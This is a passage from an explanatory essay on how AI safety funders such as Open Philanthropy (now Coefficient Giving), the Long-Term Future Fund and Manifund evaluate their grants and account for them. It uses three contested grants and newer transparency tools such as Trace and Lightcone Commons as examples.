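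Readers also can't learn much about AI from the published score. A quarter of the funder's focus areas did no better than chance, and Prieto didn't name them. The system already produced calibration charts for teams working in the same area, so publishing one for AI would have taken little extra work. It would have shown how well the AI staff predicted what their grantees would do, though not whether the grants reduced any risk.

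In a similar exercise, GiveWell gathered 660 forecasts it had made about grants between 2021 and 2023, 198 of which had results. It considered its score reasonable but thought it had a lot of work to do before the exercise was really useful. So, at least on forecasts, Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have been less careful than GiveWell.

### Looking back at AI grants

Open Philanthropy never meant to hold every grant to measurable targets. In *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, Karnofsky (2015) wrote that clear expectations and regular checks suited GiveWell's top charities, whose work was easy to quantify. He preferred to decide case by case how to evaluate grants for risky work with distant goals. He quoted an essay on political advocacy that advised funders to follow events closely and judge a group by its reputation and ability to adapt.

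He also wanted to spare grantees the long forms that many foundations require. Staff wrote up the case for a grant themselves, and often set only long-term or very general goals. This saved grantees a good deal of work, but a later reviewer can't check much against a general goal. Staying close to the grantee also makes it more likely that the reviewer is a friend.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a review of its AI grants as a group, or the reviews it planned of the OpenAI grant. It had a team that worked partly on better ways to evaluate grants meant to reduce catastrophic risks, but it closed the team in mid-2025. The team's last leader explained to Ozzie Gooen, a frequent writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, that programme staff knew more about their own fields than the team did, and that senior staff thought the team wasn't on course to answer their most important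 questions. These reasons are sensible, but closing the team leaves more of the evaluation to people who chose the grants.

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the four funds Hoffman wrote about, had trouble reviewing its grants. In 2022 a critic found that its parent organisation, EA Funds, had taken in about $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of how they turned out. Someone later pointed out that an outsider had assessed about two dozen grants from one fund. The Long-Term Future Fund had already commissioned some reviews of its own, but it was unhappy with the results and was still looking for a better approach. It said elsewhere that it was trying to work with outside groups on most of its reviews to reduce bias. One of its managers said public retrospectives would be near the top of the list if there were more time.

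By the time it closed in August 2026, the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. A commenter had once suggested that it spend 2% of its money on an outside evaluator, which would have come to about $700,000 over the fund's life. The same share of Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI grants would be about $8 million, enough to pay for a sizeable team of evaluators.

Manifund, the small platform that publishes applications, has been more open about its mistakes. It gives experts budgets to spend on AI safety projects of their choice. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) discusses past grants that Manifund thought were great and others that weren't good fits.

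Even Manifund has used money as evidence of success. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) lists among its wins a $143,000 grant from 2023 that helped to start a research group called Timaeus. The group later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This shows that Manifund spotted people whom a larger funder came to admire. But the grant would look just as successful if Coefficient Giving were mistaken about Resolution. Hoffman described this pattern, in which one funder treats another's trust as evidence.

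### Three contested grants

Three heavily criticized grants from effective altruist funders show what happens when outsiders do ask questions. Only one was for AI safety, and it came from a funder other than Open Philanthropy.

| Grant | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone Pine Games | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 | AI safety | No game had appeared when critics raised the grant |
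| Helena | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Health security policy | No clear public result |
| Wytham Abbey | Open Philanthropy | About £15 million | Conference venue | The owner decided in 2024 to sell it |

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Lone Pine Games $100,000 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum later pointed out that no game had come out, and that good free videos on the subject had existed since 2017.

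The manager who had assessed the grant replied in the same discussion that they probably wouldn't make it again, and that money had been unusually plentiful at the time. Another manager said the fund hadn't tied payments to progress, although it asked grantees for a report every six months. This manager believed that the developer had worked the promised hours, and said they would have been more inclined to ask for the money back if not. Others argued that most new ventures fail, and that $100,000 pays for only a few months of a good programmer's time.

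The critic had expected the fund to analyse grants as rigorously as GiveWell does. People who worked on the fund replied that nobody can do this for work on the long-term future, and that donors who want that rigour should give to global health instead. One of them suggested removing "EA" from the fund's name to avoid the confusion. This is a good example of the borrowed trust Hoffman had described, since the critic assumed GiveWell's standards applied to a fund that had never claimed to meet them.

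Some commenters thought the money should have gone to a health charity. Another replied that this would have broken the fund's promise to its donors, so the only fair comparison was with other projects to improve the long-term future. Someone then pointed out that funders such as Open Philanthropy can choose between the Long-Term Future Fund and a health charity, so they still have to compare the two.

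Even a finished game might have been hard to assess. *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, drew more than 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter didn't know of anyone who had gone into AI safety because of it, but another knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through it and thought a survey might find more.

Helena, which brings prominent people together to work on global problems, received its $500,000 through Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. Critics on the forum couldn't see why it was a good choice for work on health security. A member of the biosecurity staff replied, and one reader took the main point to be that the grant had a small chance of a large success. The reader calculated that a 10% chance of attracting $5 million in new funding would justify it, but withdrew the argument after someone pointed out that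 people might object to the grant on principle, whatever its expected value.

Another commenter asked Open Philanthropy to explain what success would look like and why Helena was well placed to achieve it. A third suggested that, if the reasons were confidential, a few independent people could read them under a non-disclosure agreement and report only whether they were good. The procedure would be too cumbersome to use routinely, but it would suit a large AI policy grant whose details might help the grantee's opponents.

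Wytham Abbey, the conference venue near Oxford, was by far the most expensive of the three. The money came from Open Philanthropy's programme for building up the community of people concerned about catastrophic risks. Public explanations came in late 2022, after people had begun arguing about the purchase. Critics thought a manor house was an extravagant purchase for a movement that asks people to give their money to the poor. Defenders replied that the organisers would save on hiring venues and that the building could later be sold, so its real cost was much lower than its price. Outsiders can check part of that defence by seeing how much of the money a sale recovers, but they can't check most AI research this way because it has no resale value.

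In each case, the funder gave its fullest explanation only after outsiders complained. One commenter found it odd that people said nobody scrutinised Open Philanthropy while they were scrutinising it themselves. This is a fair point, and the forum did get real answers. But readers tend to notice grants that sound strange, and a video game or an abbey sounds much stranger than general support for a research laboratory. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is 1,600 times as large as the grant for the game, but a reader scanning a list of grants would be less likely to notice it.

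### Who is owed an account

The simplest defence of Open Philanthropy is that it owes an explanation only to Tuna and Moskovitz, because the money is theirs. They can act on what they hear. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work that together made up less than 5% of its giving, and it declined to pay for research into whether digital minds might matter morally. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. In 2025 Good Ventures became willing to fund research on digital minds.

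Open Philanthropy answered to its donors, but they didn't seem to be responding to measured results. Moskovitz said that defending grants he wasn't convinced by took time and energy, which he had less of than money. A donor may reasonably decide on that basis, but the decision doesn't show whether the grants were working.

Gooen argued in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had great power over effective altruism and avoided the responsibilities that usually come with it. He thought many members assumed that the movement's leaders were partly accountable to them, while the leaders mostly disagreed. A reply shown on the forum without a name, but apparently from Moskovitz, mentioned practical and theoretical difficulties with being accountable to the community. It added that the community was hardly accountable to Open Philanthropy either. The funder could withhold money after something went wrong,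 but it couldn't have stopped Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, from giving interviews.

His reply seems reasonable, because sharing a donor's goals doesn't alone give members of a movement a right to supervise the donor. But he also wrote that he no longer planned to take part in the forum. Much of what outsiders know about the OpenAI grant comes from comments he made there, and they had no other regular way to question him in public.

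Other donors have a stronger claim. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described Open Philanthropy's major turn towards working with other philanthropists as Good Ventures' spending approached the level its founders wanted. Such donors already supply a substantial part of the money, and Coefficient Giving is looking for more who can give at least $250,000 a year. They can ask to see the AI team's record before committing money. If they do, Coefficient Giving will have a practical reason to keep a record that outsiders can understand, even if it never publishes it.

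Grantees mostly need to know what the funder expects of them. The critic who had run an advocacy group in Washington asked how many bills, press mentions or meetings with officials Open Philanthropy would have expected for $2 million. He said that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have changed the group's plans or turned the work down. Most grantees would find it hard to complain, because the same funder may decide whether to renew their grants. Gooen noted that this makes people reluctant to discuss the funder openly.

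Arguments that funders have a duty to the public often start with tax. American donors can usually deduct gifts to a charitable foundation from their taxable income, within limits, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost. In return, private foundations must file public tax returns that list their grants. This is a good argument for publishing names and amounts, but a weaker one for publishing reasons, which the law doesn't require. It also can't justify stricter rules for AI grants, because a foundation that pays for malaria nets gets the same tax relief.

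The public has a stronger claim to an account of grants that aim to change policy than of grants for technical research. Some AI grants pay for people who advise lawmakers or campaign for rules that everyone will have to follow, including those who disagree with them. Families who receive malaria nets don't get a vote on the grant either, but they can decide not to use the nets. A fair disclosure rule would also cover AI companies and others who lobby against those grantees, since a funder would be at a disadvantage if it alone had to reveal its plans.

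Coefficient Giving seems to accept part of this argument. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies affected by the policy work it funds. This removes a motive for bias in later grants, though the public won't learn from it what those grants achieve.

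### New checks from outside

Several projects now give outsiders more information about AI safety funding, and some let them act on it.

| Check | What outsiders can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Who paid whom, how much and when | Download the data and correct mistakes |
| Lightcone Commons | What a round funded; prospective funders also see applications and most evaluations | Join as a funder with $100,000 a year, and choose whose advice to follow |
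| Transformative AI Fund | Quarterly reports, promised from late 2026 | Give to the fund or stop giving |
| Giving What We Can | Whether it trusts a fund's judgement | Follow its recommendations |

Manifund runs Trace, a free database of AI safety funding. At its launch, it covered $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, according to *Announcing Trace*. A reader can look up a laboratory and see who has funded it, which used to require searching several websites. The records don't show what the money achieved. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels for cause areas, and that the totals for funders who don't report their grants are guesses.

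Trace takes much of its data from Coefficient Giving's own website, which is slow to list some of the largest grants. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found at the start of November that the site's public database still lacked the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which total more than $240 million. The two funds that make most of the AI grants had listed about $287 million for 2026 so far, less than Coefficient Giving says it spent on AI in August alone. Coefficient Giving often adds grants later with earlier dates, so the gap may close. Trace also collects recipients' announcements, which could help it find missing grants sooner.

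Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Its evaluators recommend grants, and each funder decides whose recommendations to follow. Before committing money, a prospective funder can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations, and simulate where the money would go. Lightcone Commons also keeps records that help funders judge each evaluator's past advice. Its first round was expected to give out about $45 million, and it has since published a report on what the round funded.

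This is a real check for people who can give $100,000 a year, because they can move their money from one evaluator to another. It is less independent of the existing funders than it may look, since Moskovitz is one of its donors and several of the 15 evaluators have run or advised other AI safety funds. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money that funders entrust to them, so they would share $900,000 if they advised on all $45 million. They earn this by persuading funders to trust them, and they are paid long before anyone can know whether the grants worked.

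The Long-Term Future Fund's last managers took more care not to give a new team a reputation it hadn't earned. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, they explained that they were closing the fund instead of handing over its name, because its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, promised quarterly reports that would break down its grants and explain typical ones. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* invited readers to judge the new fund by those reports, the first of which is due before the end of 2026.

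The research team at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, examines how well a fund chooses grants before deciding whether to send donors' money there. In 2026 it approached eight candidates that work on catastrophic risks. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. Until it has finished those evaluations, Giving What We Can will hold back at least part of the donations it has received for catastrophic risks since October.
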